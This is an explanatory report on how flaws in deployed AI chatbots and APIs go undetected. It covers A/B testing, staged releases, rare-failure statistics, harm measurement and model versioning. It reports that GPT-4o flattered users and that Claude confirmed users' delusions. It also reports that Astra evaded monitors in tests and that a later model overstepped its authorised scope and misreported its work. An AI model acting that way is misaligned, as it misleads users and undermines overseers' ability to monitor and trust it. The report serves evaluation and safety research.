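The A/B test probably included enough users to detect HH's flattery. OpenAI has not disclosed the number, but one user in every thousand would have been about 500,000 people. A test of that size can still miss a very rare failure, as the next section explains, but HH's flattery was common enough that users complained about it as soon as they had the model.

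A much smaller test could have been enough if it had measured sycophancy, because a common behaviour can be detected with little data. In an invented example, suppose reviewers had read 1,000 answers from each version and judged 5 per cent of the old version's answers and 10 per cent of the new version's to be sycophantic. A gap that large would almost never arise by chance.

The measures OpenAI did use probably favoured the flaw. It had trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then evaluated it partly by the same ratings. A model that flatters people can score well on both, and people may also use it more often. Adding more users to the test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. A short trial also measures whether people enjoy praise this week, not whether they make worse decisions a few months later.

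OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when an A/B test looks good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing by experts and sometimes offer an early "alpha" version to users who volunteer. The new tests should help with sycophancy, but the next flaw may be one that no existing test covers, and the expert testers and volunteers matter more for catching that kind of flaw.

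### Staged access in 2026

An A/B test normally assigns users at random, but in 2026 AI companies also released some of their most capable models to selected organisations first, mainly because of fears that people would use them for cyberattacks. Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to about 50 organisations, according to Dataconomy (2026). In June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the US government's request. Altman told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer", according to a report cited in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026).

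One of the two sets of restrictions on GPT-6 Astra, released in September, concerned its ability to find unknown security flaws and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it would give full access for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, then expand it through Daybreak Blue, part of its programme for security defenders. Fortune (2026) reported that the testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI planned to watch how the model performed among them before expanding access.

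OpenAI also restricted the general version, which refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks. It opened this version to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and promised it to paying ChatGPT users and API customers within days. The limited start was partly for safety, but a spokesperson told Fortune that it would also give OpenAI time to add computing capacity for a very large model.

The first stage lasted about two days. Subscribers to the expensive Pro plan, who were used to getting new models on launch day, complained about the wait, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*. Altman apologised, and OpenAI offered paying users a reset of their usage allowance for each day they went without Astra, according to Mint's *GPT‑6 Astra rollout*. By 5 September the company had opened the model to all Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users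 in ChatGPT Work and its coding tool Codex, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *奥尔特曼致歉“GPT-6 Astra AI上线混乱”* (2026). OpenAI had taken longer than two days to recognise the GPT-4o flaw, with its whole audience using that model.

Even a longer stage might have missed a flaw of that kind. Security teams at large organisations are good testers of cybersecurity features, but they don't represent the people who use the product later. They are unlikely to tell a model about a business idea such as a soggy cereal cafe, or to ask it whether to leave their partner.

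Staged access is better suited to limiting deliberate misuse, because the restrictions can stay in place after the general release. They still depend on the model refusing prohibited requests. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cybersecurity rules, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI chose a slower rollout for GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model released to selected security customers on 5 November. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI planned to extend access over several weeks to the other customers it had approved for such work.

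For the general version of Astra, OpenAI also relied on monitoring after release. Automated classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools, and can stop an action that appears unauthorised. This could shorten the time it takes to detect an agent that exceeds its instructions, but would do little about a chatbot that agrees too readily in ordinary conversation. Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model could sometimes evade the company's monitors when instructed to in tests, although it was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions overall.

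The surest way to limit exposure is to stop a model before it is released. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because the model did not stay within its authorised scope well enough, and because of how it reported its work to users. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had promised to treat behaviour problems like these as grounds for blocking a launch.

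Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, went to Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users and API customers on the same day, 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Early testers had complained that GPT-6.2 models got stuck in unproductive loops, stopped before finishing tasks and gave confusing answers. OpenAI responded that some testers had missed last-minute improvements (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). If so, those testers had not tried the version customers received. The late changes may well have fixed the faults they found, but they could not have noticed any new faults the changes introduced.

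## Rare failures multiplied by hundreds of millions of users

A flaw much rarer than GPT-4o's flattery, which users noticed at once, can pass every test before release and still affect people daily. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users answers far more messages than testers could read, so developers have to estimate how often a model will do something they may never have seen it do.

### Expected failures and the chance of at least one

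Suppose a model handles n interactions and each one fails with probability p. Exposure times the failure rate is then np, so a million interactions at one in a million give one expected failure. The actual number may be zero. Each interaction goes well with probability 1 − p and, if the interactions are independent, all n go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore:

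**1 − (1 − p)^n**

If each interaction has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the probability of at least one failure in a million interactions is about 0.63. There are no failures about 37 per cent of the time and two or more about 26 per cent of the time, which keeps the average at one.

If each interaction with a model has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in ten million interactions exceeds 99.99 per cent. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) concludes that behaviour nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent once a model is in public use. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about agents, which might delete a database or send money irreversibly. If more than a billion people ran agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion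 failure could happen many times.

### What a clean test can rule out

When a tester runs m prompts and sees no failures, the "rule of three" gives a 95 per cent upper confidence limit of about 3/m on the failure rate. Statisticians usually rule out any rate p that would produce no failures less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest remaining rate satisfies (1 − p)^m = 0.05. For small p, the natural logarithm of the left side is close to −mp, and the logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so p is about 3/m.

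| Tests without a failure | Highest rate not ruled out | Failures a day at that rate, with a billion messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The last column assumes a volume that ChatGPT's consumer plans had passed by mid-2025. Its figures are upper limits, and the true numbers could be zero. After 10,000 clean tests, a developer cannot tell a model that never fails from one that fails 300,000 times a day. These limits hold only if the test prompts are a random sample of what users will ask.

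Published safety tests are often smaller than that. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a study that found no cheating of one kind in 2,800 runs of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a rate as high as about one in 930.

Reichherzer and colleagues also show why an upper limit on the failure rate is a poor guide to whether a repair worked. They further trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to write code that compares two secret passwords safely. The unsafe version of the code takes slightly longer for some inputs than for others, which can reveal something about the secret. The original and retrained models typically produced no unsafe code in 2,000 runs each, so the test could not show whether the training had helped. A few hundred thousand runs were needed to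 show that it had.

### Forecasting from the prompts closest to failure

A test that records only "failed" or "did not fail" doesn't measure how likely each prompt is to cause a failure. One prompt may get a harmful answer once in 50 tries and another once in 50 million, but if the tester asks each once, both will probably look safe. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a forecasting method that uses these differences in probability. Most of them work at Anthropic, and they tested the method on its Claude models.

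The researchers start by measuring each test prompt's elicitation probability, the probability that a single sampled response to it shows a specified behaviour. They can ask the same question many times and count how often the behaviour appears. They can also pick one specific harmful answer and calculate the probability that the model would write it, which takes less computation because it requires no repeated sampling.

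The next step is to convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-a-century flood from a few decades of records. It suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in a straight line as the score increases. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to scores that no test prompt reached.

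In an invented example with only two points, the top 1 per cent of 1,000 test prompts have scores above −2.0 and the top 0.1 per cent have scores above −1.5, so the threshold rises by 0.5 when the group becomes ten times smaller. The worst of 100,000 prompts should be at about the top 0.001 per cent, two more tenfold steps, with a score of −0.5. A score of −1.5 means that the worst test prompt produced the behaviour about 1 per cent of the time, and a score of −0.5 means that the worst of the 100,000 should produce it about 19 per cent of the time.

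The same line also forecasts the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50 per cent, and the chance of at least one harmful answer if users send every prompt once. That chance can be high even if each prompt is very unlikely to produce a harmful answer. For example, if 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing one, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 86 per cent.

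Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In their wider set of worst-prompt experiments, 72 per cent were.

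Some of the misses were very large. The average error in the wider set was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72 per cent figure cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have been off by at least three and a half orders of magnitude on average. Most of these errors were in tiny probabilities, however, and the average absolute error was below 0.02.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that underestimates of risk can miss real failures, while overestimates cause false alarms and waste auditors' time. Jones and colleagues' method underestimated the true risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. For a developer deciding whether to release a model, a method that tends to overestimate risk is probably better than one that tends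 to underestimate it.

Calculating the probability of one specific answer misses every other wording of the same harmful content. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test with repeated sampling on Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a keyword to identify useful instructions. The method correctly predicted when some prompt would succeed more than half the time in 75 per cent of cases. They also tested the method on ordinary assistants, using 100,000 different system prompts and multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. Its forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, though a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does in open-ended work.

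The harder problem is that a real release requires extrapolating much further than these experiments did. Their simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests, while going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion messages means extending the line by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend that far but did not check, because generating the answers would cost too much. With only ten points to fit, a small error in the slope causes a larger error in the forecast the further the line is extended. The forecasts also depend on future prompts coming from the same source as the test prompts, which won't hold if people change their prompts after seeing what works or start using the model for something new.

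Jones and colleagues also suggest using the method after release. A provider could track the highest elicitation probability in real traffic and estimate how much longer the model can run before a serious failure becomes likely. With fresh data, the provider would not have to extrapolate as far, and there would be less mismatch between testing and real use.

### Estimating the failure rate of a single prompt

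Both kinds of forecast depend on knowing small probabilities accurately, and measuring them by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first showed how much risk a test can miss when it checks only one answer per request. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests from a standard test set, without any tricks to get around the models' safety training. They recorded one answer to each request, with the model always choosing the most likely next word. They then drew 10,000 random answers to each request and had another model judge all the answers.

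| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B is the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts, not the share of attempts on which the model complied. The comparison still matters for choosing between models, because Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe on one attempt but ended ten percentage points apart.

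Some of the increase may come from errors by the judge. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. Suppose a model never gave a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flagged one answer in 10,000 at random. With 10,000 answers per request, about 63 per cent of requests would get at least one false alarm. A judge accurate enough for a test of 300 answers may therefore be far too unreliable for one of 3 million.

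Angell and colleagues avoided drawing so many samples by using importance sampling, an old statistical technique for rare events. They built a deliberately unsafe variant of the model and sampled harmful answers from it. Because the original model gives those answers much less often, they weighted each one by its probability under the original divided by its probability under the variant.

Suppose the unsafe variant gives 100 harmful answers in 500 attempts, and each of those answers is 2,000 times less likely under the original model. The weighted total is 100 ÷ 2,000, or 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimated failure rate of one in 10,000. Five hundred samples from the original model would probably contain no failures.

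In practice the weights vary, and the estimate becomes unstable if the original model fails in ways that the variant rarely does. Angell and colleagues therefore searched for a variant close enough to the original to keep the weights steady. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's parameters, so outside researchers cannot apply it to a hosted model without the provider's help. It also covers only single answers from models that don't reason at length before replying.

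Angell and colleagues used estimates that needed less compute to test how much wording matters. They had another model paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective, and the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate rose from five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A low failure rate for one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model will respond safely when someone else words the same request differently. Estimates across many prompts were more useful, since data from 30 per cent of the paraphrases predicted the worst-case risk in the other 70 per cent fairly well.

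Researchers have since estimated lower probabilities. Reichherzer and colleagues reverse the change that safety training made to a model until the failure is common enough to measure, then calculate its probability in the trained model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements, and the method worked for probabilities down to about one in 100,000 with about 1,000 labelled answers. Yang and colleagues estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion, but only on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion weights, and some of the events were simple, such as certain words appearing. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, without an unsafe variant, and devote more of the sampling to unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards a failure.

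Like the offline tests that missed GPT-4o's flattery, all of these methods can measure only a failure that someone has already defined.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

To forecast how many failures will occur in real use, a developer also needs realistic prompts in realistic proportions. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that the company now uses in its safety reviews. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take conversations from an earlier model, remove identifying details, and have the candidate model write the next reply. They then measure how often the replies show unwanted behaviour. Because the prompts come from real users, the candidate model is also less likely to identify the conversation as a test.

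The forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares forecasts for GPT-5.4 with what happened after release. When the rate of an unwanted behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92 per cent of the time. Such predictions would help a developer decide whether an update is better or worse than the model it replaces.

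Forecasting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI also tried predicting failure rates in its own traffic from rates measured on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The failures ranged from common to 10,000 times rarer, and 95 per cent of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. A forecast of 1,000 failures a day could mean between about 90 and 11,000. Such forecasts can separate rare problems from common ones, but they are not precise enough to estimate how many people a problem will affect.

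By the rule of three, a million replayed conversations without a failure would still be consistent with up to 3,000 failures a day at a billion messages a day. Replay also cannot show how a conversation would develop if the model's agreement changed what the user said next, because the candidate model writes only the next reply.

### How many ChatGPT users show signs of distress

Providers can also measure what happens after release. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. These groups overlap.

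Applied to 800 million weekly users, the percentages come to 560,000 people for psychosis or mania and 1.2 million for suicidal planning, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. These figures count users in distress rather than model failures, so the 1.2 million includes anyone who tells ChatGPT about a suicide plan and gets a helpline number and a kind reply.

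OpenAI reported that 0.05 per cent of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts, which at mid-2025 volumes is about 1.3 million messages a day. Estimating the number of harmful replies requires knowing how often the model responds badly to these messages. There would be 13,000 harmful replies a day if the rate were one in 100, and 130 if it were one in 10,000.

OpenAI did not say how often replies fell short of its standards in ordinary traffic, only that an update to GPT-5 had cut the rate by an estimated 65 per cent. That could mean a fall from 10 per cent to 3.5 or from 0.1 per cent to 0.035. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the updated model met the standards 91 per cent of the time, up from 77 per cent before the update. But OpenAI chose those conversations because models were likely to fail on them, so the 9 per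 cent failure rate does not apply to everyday use.

The figures also warrant caution because they come from OpenAI. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes Steven Adler, who formerly led safety projects at the company, as saying that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. OpenAI did publish figures that produced alarming headlines, but it published them alongside claims of improvement and left out the rate that would have let outsiders count failures.

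### Anthropic's study of Claude conversations

Anthropic came closer to measuring the model's own behaviour in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used AI classifiers to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace their moral judgments, or lead them to act against their own values. They called this "disempowerment potential" and rated it from none to severe.

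The most common severe kind was reality-distortion potential, in which Claude confirmed a delusional belief or gave fabricated information. It appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Anthropic puts the severe rates at about one in 2,100 for value judgments and one in 6,000 for actions. In some severe cases, Claude told users over dozens of exchanges that government agencies were stalking them, as they believed, or confirmed that they were prophets.

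"Potential" means that such a conversation could mislead someone, whether or not it did. A user might be writing a novel, or might not believe the answer. Sharma and colleagues therefore also looked for signs that people had adopted a false belief and acted on it, and found them in 0.048 per cent of conversations. They looked in both moderate and severe cases, which together made up about 0.48 per cent of conversations, so roughly one in ten of these cases showed signs of a real effect. Because the search covered moderate cases too, comparing the 0.048 per cent with the 0.076 per cent for severe cases does not show that most severe cases did harm.

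Even that figure relies on what users wrote in the chat. Someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never come back to say so, so Sharma and colleagues consider their count of actual effects a likely lower bound. The classifiers could, however, have inflated the severe figure. More than 95 per cent of their ratings were within one level of a human's, but a one-level error can turn a "moderate" case into a "severe" one, and moderate cases were about five times as common. If the classifiers had wrongly rated a tenth of the moderate cases as severe, those cases would make up more than half of all the severe ratings.

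Sharma and colleagues estimated that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality-distortion potential. The estimate applies the rate from Claude conversations to a product whose users may want different things. About 40 per cent of the Claude conversations involved software development, and fewer than 1 per cent of those had moderate or severe potential of any kind, compared with about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. A chatbot that people use mainly for personal advice could have a much higher rate even if its model behaved like Claude.

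The rate may also be changing. In conversations that users chose to rate, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic could not determine why, since the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, much as they had with GPT-4o's flattery.

### When a large count means large harm

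A large count is weak evidence of large harm if many of the cases are mistakes. OpenAI's 0.07 per cent is 700 users in every million. If its system wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,900, about 350 of those 700 would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and compares it to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. It accepts some false alarms to miss fewer real cases. Missed cases lower the estimate, so the true number could be higher or lower than the published one.

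Even an accurate count wouldn't show whether ChatGPT attracts suicidal or psychotic people or makes them worse. Among 800 million people, many will be suicidal or psychotic in any given week, whether or not they use a chatbot. Researchers would have to compare ChatGPT's users with similar people who don't use it, and OpenAI's post doesn't include such a comparison. The weekly figures also can't be added up to get a yearly total, because the same person may be counted in many weeks.

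Not knowing what would have happened without the chatbot matters just as much in an individual case. A man whom a chatbot encouraged in a delusion might have found the same encouragement on a web forum, or he might have told a friend who persuaded him to see a doctor. A count of bad conversations also leaves out other people in distress whom the chatbot may have helped. Sharma and colleagues call for user interviews, studies that follow people over several conversations, and randomised trials. An A/B test could provide a comparison sooner if the provider also measured how users were doing.

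These objections are reasons to doubt that all 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania were harmed. But a small average rate can also hide serious harm, because failures are not spread evenly among users. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one conversation in 300, and disempowerment potential was more common the more vulnerable the user was. Where Claude distorted reality, the problem usually grew during the conversation as the user asked for confirmation, received it, and built on it. The formula np gives the same number whether a thousand harmful answers reach a thousand people who each dismiss one, or 20 people who are each told 50 times that their family is plotting against them.

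Clustering also makes such a flaw hard to find with random tests. A flaw might appear only with severely vulnerable users, in one of every 1,000 conversations they have. If their conversations make up about one in 300 of the total, the flaw's overall rate is about one in 300,000, and 10,000 randomly chosen conversations would have only a 3 per cent chance of revealing it. In a product with 100 million conversations a day, it would appear more than 300 times a day. A developer who instead tested 3,000 realistic conversations with severely vulnerable users would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

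## How flaws pass through APIs into other companies' products

A flaw in a model can reach people who have never opened ChatGPT or Claude, because other companies build products on the same models through APIs. A provider can move its own chatbot's users to a repaired version in about a day, but it often can't do this for products built on its API, because the companies that make them can choose which version to use and when to switch.

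### From the base model to the customer

Suppose a tax-advice app uses a model that sometimes invents deductions. The developer offers the model through an endpoint, an address where other companies' software sends requests. The app's maker may call that endpoint directly or buy access from a cloud platform, such as Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft's Azure. Either way, the app passes an invented deduction on to a customer, who then claims it.

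| Who | What they can see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the base model | Training data and test results | The weights |
| Provider running the endpoint | Requests and answers, where contracts let it keep them | The version behind a name, filters, access |
| Cloud platform | Traffic on its own service | Its own filters, how it runs the model, its retirement dates |
| Maker of the app | Its own logs and customers' complaints | The prompt, the version it calls, checks on answers |
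| Customer | The answer and its consequences | Whether to rely on the app |

A tax app's customer may not learn that the model invented a deduction until the tax office writes months later, and will then probably complain to the app's maker. The maker can rewrite its prompt or switch models, but this protects only its own customers. To protect anyone else, it has to persuade the provider, which is often also the model's developer, that the fault lies in the model and not in the app. Each of these steps adds to the detection delay.

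A cloud platform can also change how a model behaves. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that Azure filters content by default in a way that OpenAI's own API does not. Some platforms store a model's weights at lower precision, with fewer digits, to save memory, which can alter its answers. Of the seven platforms Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI disclosed the precision it used for each model.

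Platforms may also keep offering a model after its developer has retired it. Anthropic removed Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Bedrock listed the model until 10 September, 143 days later. For a model developed by Cohere, the gap was 338 days. A flaw in either model could have persisted on the platform for months after the developer stopped offering the model itself.

### Aliases and snapshots

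Software that calls a model has to send the model's name. The name gpt-4o-2024-11-20 refers to a snapshot, a version that does not change while OpenAI offers it. The shorter name gpt-4o is an alias, which OpenAI can point to a newer version without the customer doing anything. Calling a snapshot by its exact name is called pinning.

Google offers aliases such as gemini-flash-latest and promises two weeks' notice by email before it changes the model an alias points to. The Chinese company DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in 19 months, according to Abraham and Bucknall.

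A name that once meant a particular model can also become an alias for a different one. On 26 February 2026 Google announced that it would shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview 11 days later, on 9 March. It then pointed that name to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A name without a date may still refer to a fixed version, as Anthropic's undated names have since its Claude 4.6 models.

Pinning keeps a customer on the same model, but the provider can still change its filters or the software that runs the model. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites Anthropic's report on three bugs that affected Claude Sonnet 4 in August 2025. Customers would have seen no change in the API, but the bugs included routing errors that affected up to 16 per cent of requests and a fault that inserted stray characters into answers.

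### What providers disclose about updates

Abraham and Bucknall call an update silent if it materially changes what users experience and the provider does not disclose it. They scored nine API providers on 29 questions about their disclosures, using public documents, terms of service and ordinary API access. One person did the scoring and a co-author checked the evidence, but no second person scored the providers independently.

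All nine providers offered versioned names, but only five documented a snapshot that customers could pin, and only two published a central list showing which snapshot each alias pointed to. Eight kept a public changelog, but these covered launches and prices much better than changes in how existing models behaved. Three or four providers documented such changes (the paper gives both numbers), and two flagged those that affected safety.

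None of the seven companies with both a chatbot and an API disclosed which model snapshot the chatbot used. So a developer who reads that a chatbot has started giving dangerous advice cannot tell from these disclosures whether its own product uses the same snapshot.

None of the nine providers gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were calling was the one in the provider's published safety tests. This is technically possible, at least for the model's files. The hosting company Replicate labels each version with a code computed from its contents, so any change produces a different code. Outsiders could run their own tests to look for changes, but six of the providers had terms that restricted benchmarking or could be read as restricting it.

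These results describe what providers publish, not how often they change their models. A provider with a poor changelog may have changed very little.

Aliases let customers get improvements without editing their code. Google's auto-updated aliases always point to the latest stable model, and DeepSeek kept its old names so that existing software would continue to work. These benefits explain why a model changes under a fixed name, but not why a provider would leave the change out of its changelog. A company may want to hide the details of a new filter from people trying to get around it, but it could still publish the date of the change.

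### How pinning can protect a product or keep it flawed

A product pinned to one of the dated GPT-4o snapshots on OpenAI's retirement lists would have avoided the sycophantic update that ChatGPT users received in April 2025, because those snapshots are all from 2024. But a product pinned to a flawed snapshot also keeps that flaw.

Suppose 1,000 products use the same model, with 600 calling an alias and 400 pinned to the current snapshot. If the provider points the alias to a flawed update, the flaw reaches the 600 products at once but not the other 400. A rollback after five days would limit the exposure to 600 × 5, or 3,000 product-days.

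Now suppose the flaw is in the old snapshot and the update fixes it. The 600 products on the alias get the fix immediately. The other 400 keep the flaw until their makers move to the new version. If half of the remaining products move every 60 days, 200 still have the flaw after 60 days and 100 after 120. The total is:

**400 × 60 ÷ ln 2 ≈ 34,600 product-days**

The average product takes about 87 days to move, which is the half-life divided by ln 2 (about 0.69). The old flaw causes more than 11 times as much exposure as the bad update, even though it affects fewer products. This result depends on how quickly the provider notices the bad update and rolls it back. If that took 58 days instead of five, the two would cause about the same exposure.

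A product-day is a crude unit because it counts a hobbyist's tool the same as a bank's customer-service system. If the largest companies pin their products to a fixed model version and take longest to approve a new one, a count of products could greatly understate the number of people exposed to an old flaw.

The provider can end the exposure sooner by retiring the snapshot. If it did so 60 days after the fix, exposure would total about 17,300 product-days, but the 200 products still using the snapshot would break unless the provider moved them to another model. Waiting 180 days would reduce the number of products at risk of breaking to 50 but raise total exposure to about 30,300 product-days.

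### Unpinned calls and tests before an update

Researchers who study software quality generally treat an unpinned model as a fault in the code that calls it. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues, 2025) lists it among five "code smells", habits that make software less reliable or harder to maintain but aren't necessarily bugs. The paper's automated check of 200 open-source projects found unpinned calls in 72 of them (36 per cent).

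The tool seems fairly accurate. In *LLM Code Smells*, Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026) tested a later version against hand-labelled files. It found 86 per cent of the unpinned calls, and 87 per cent of its alerts for this fault were correct. However, 36 per cent is the share of projects with at least one unpinned call, not the share of products that would receive a bad update. Some of those projects may have few or no users.

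Pinning lets a company trace an answer to a known model version and decide when to switch versions. This works well if someone at the company regularly reviews newer versions. If nobody does, an alias may be safer, because it at least delivers the provider's fixes.

Software engineers use regression tests to check that something that worked before still works. Chishti and colleagues propose adapting these tests so that companies can tell whether a new version of a language model will break their product. First, the company writes down what the model must do, such as always produce valid JSON, a data format that other programs can read. It then groups its tests by risk, so that a gain in one area cannot hide a failure in another. Finally, it blocks the new version if the results for any group fall below a set standard.

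Researchers ran 25 prompts on seven Claude models, repeating each prompt three to five times. Tests of database and login code gave stable results, but newer models often failed on structured output. Claude Opus 4.5 wrapped its answers in extra data, and Sonnet 4.5 returned errors on some JSON tasks. A person reading the answer in a chat window might hardly notice the difference, but a program that expects a certain format could stop working.

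Chishti and colleagues also saw Sonnet 4 pass all the tests for one database function and fail one of them the next day, which they took as a sign of an unannounced change. This is weak evidence because they used the public web interface, which did not show the exact version, and because language models can give different answers to the same prompt.

Tests this small can easily miss rare failures, since a prompt that succeeds five times in a row could still fail as often as 45 per cent of the time. Blocking a new version works only if the product is pinned to a specific model version. A product that calls an alias may already be serving the new version to customers when the tests begin.

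### Retirement notices

A company can use a pinned snapshot only until the provider retires it. As of November 2026, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, and three months for specialised variants and image models. Previews sometimes get only two weeks. OpenAI can give less notice for safety or legal reasons. On 14 October 2026, it gave three months' notice that it would shut down several versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. One developer complained on OpenAI's forum that this was "without required notice".

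In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Once the model is retired, requests to it fail. Microsoft sets a retirement date 18 months after a model's launch and sends a reminder at least 60 days before that date.

Microsoft also lets customers with standard deployments choose how to handle model upgrades. They can upgrade whenever a new default version appears, upgrade only when Microsoft retires the old one, or refuse automatic upgrades and let the product stop working. When Microsoft retired two GPT-4o versions on 31 March 2026, it moved standard deployments to GPT-5.1. An automatic upgrade keeps the product running but can introduce a flaw that the product's maker has never tested for.

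Companies further down the chain may have less time to switch models. The cloud company DigitalOcean gives its customers 14 days' notice before it retires a model. *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, a notice from the automation service Make, warned users that workflows using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date. Those users had to find the affected steps and choose another model.

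Anthropic says it retires models to free computing capacity for new releases. It acknowledges that this forces customers to switch models and deprives researchers of models they are studying. It has committed to keeping the weights and hopes to make past models available again. OpenAI's *Deprecations* cites reliability, declining use and making it easier for developers to choose a model as reasons for retiring models.

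A provider can retire a model from its own chatbot much earlier than from its API. OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 without changing the API. According to Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026), OpenAI said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. API customers can use some versions of GPT-4o for another 11 months.

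### What happened when providers retired models

Many projects switch models only after the old one has stopped working. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched GitHub for commits (recorded changes to a project's code) in which developers moved away from a model that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google was retiring. Of 22,555 commits between 2024 and 2026, Kim matched 5,139 to an official retirement, and 3,933 of those involved a model that had already shut down.

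Two graduate researchers read a sample of 300 matched commits and judged only 62 per cent of them to be genuine migrations. After adjusting for this, Kim estimated that 82 per cent of migrations came after the shutdown date. The median migration came 39 days after that date. Popular projects were no more likely to migrate on time than obscure ones, and projects that had already been through one retirement were just as likely to be late for the next.

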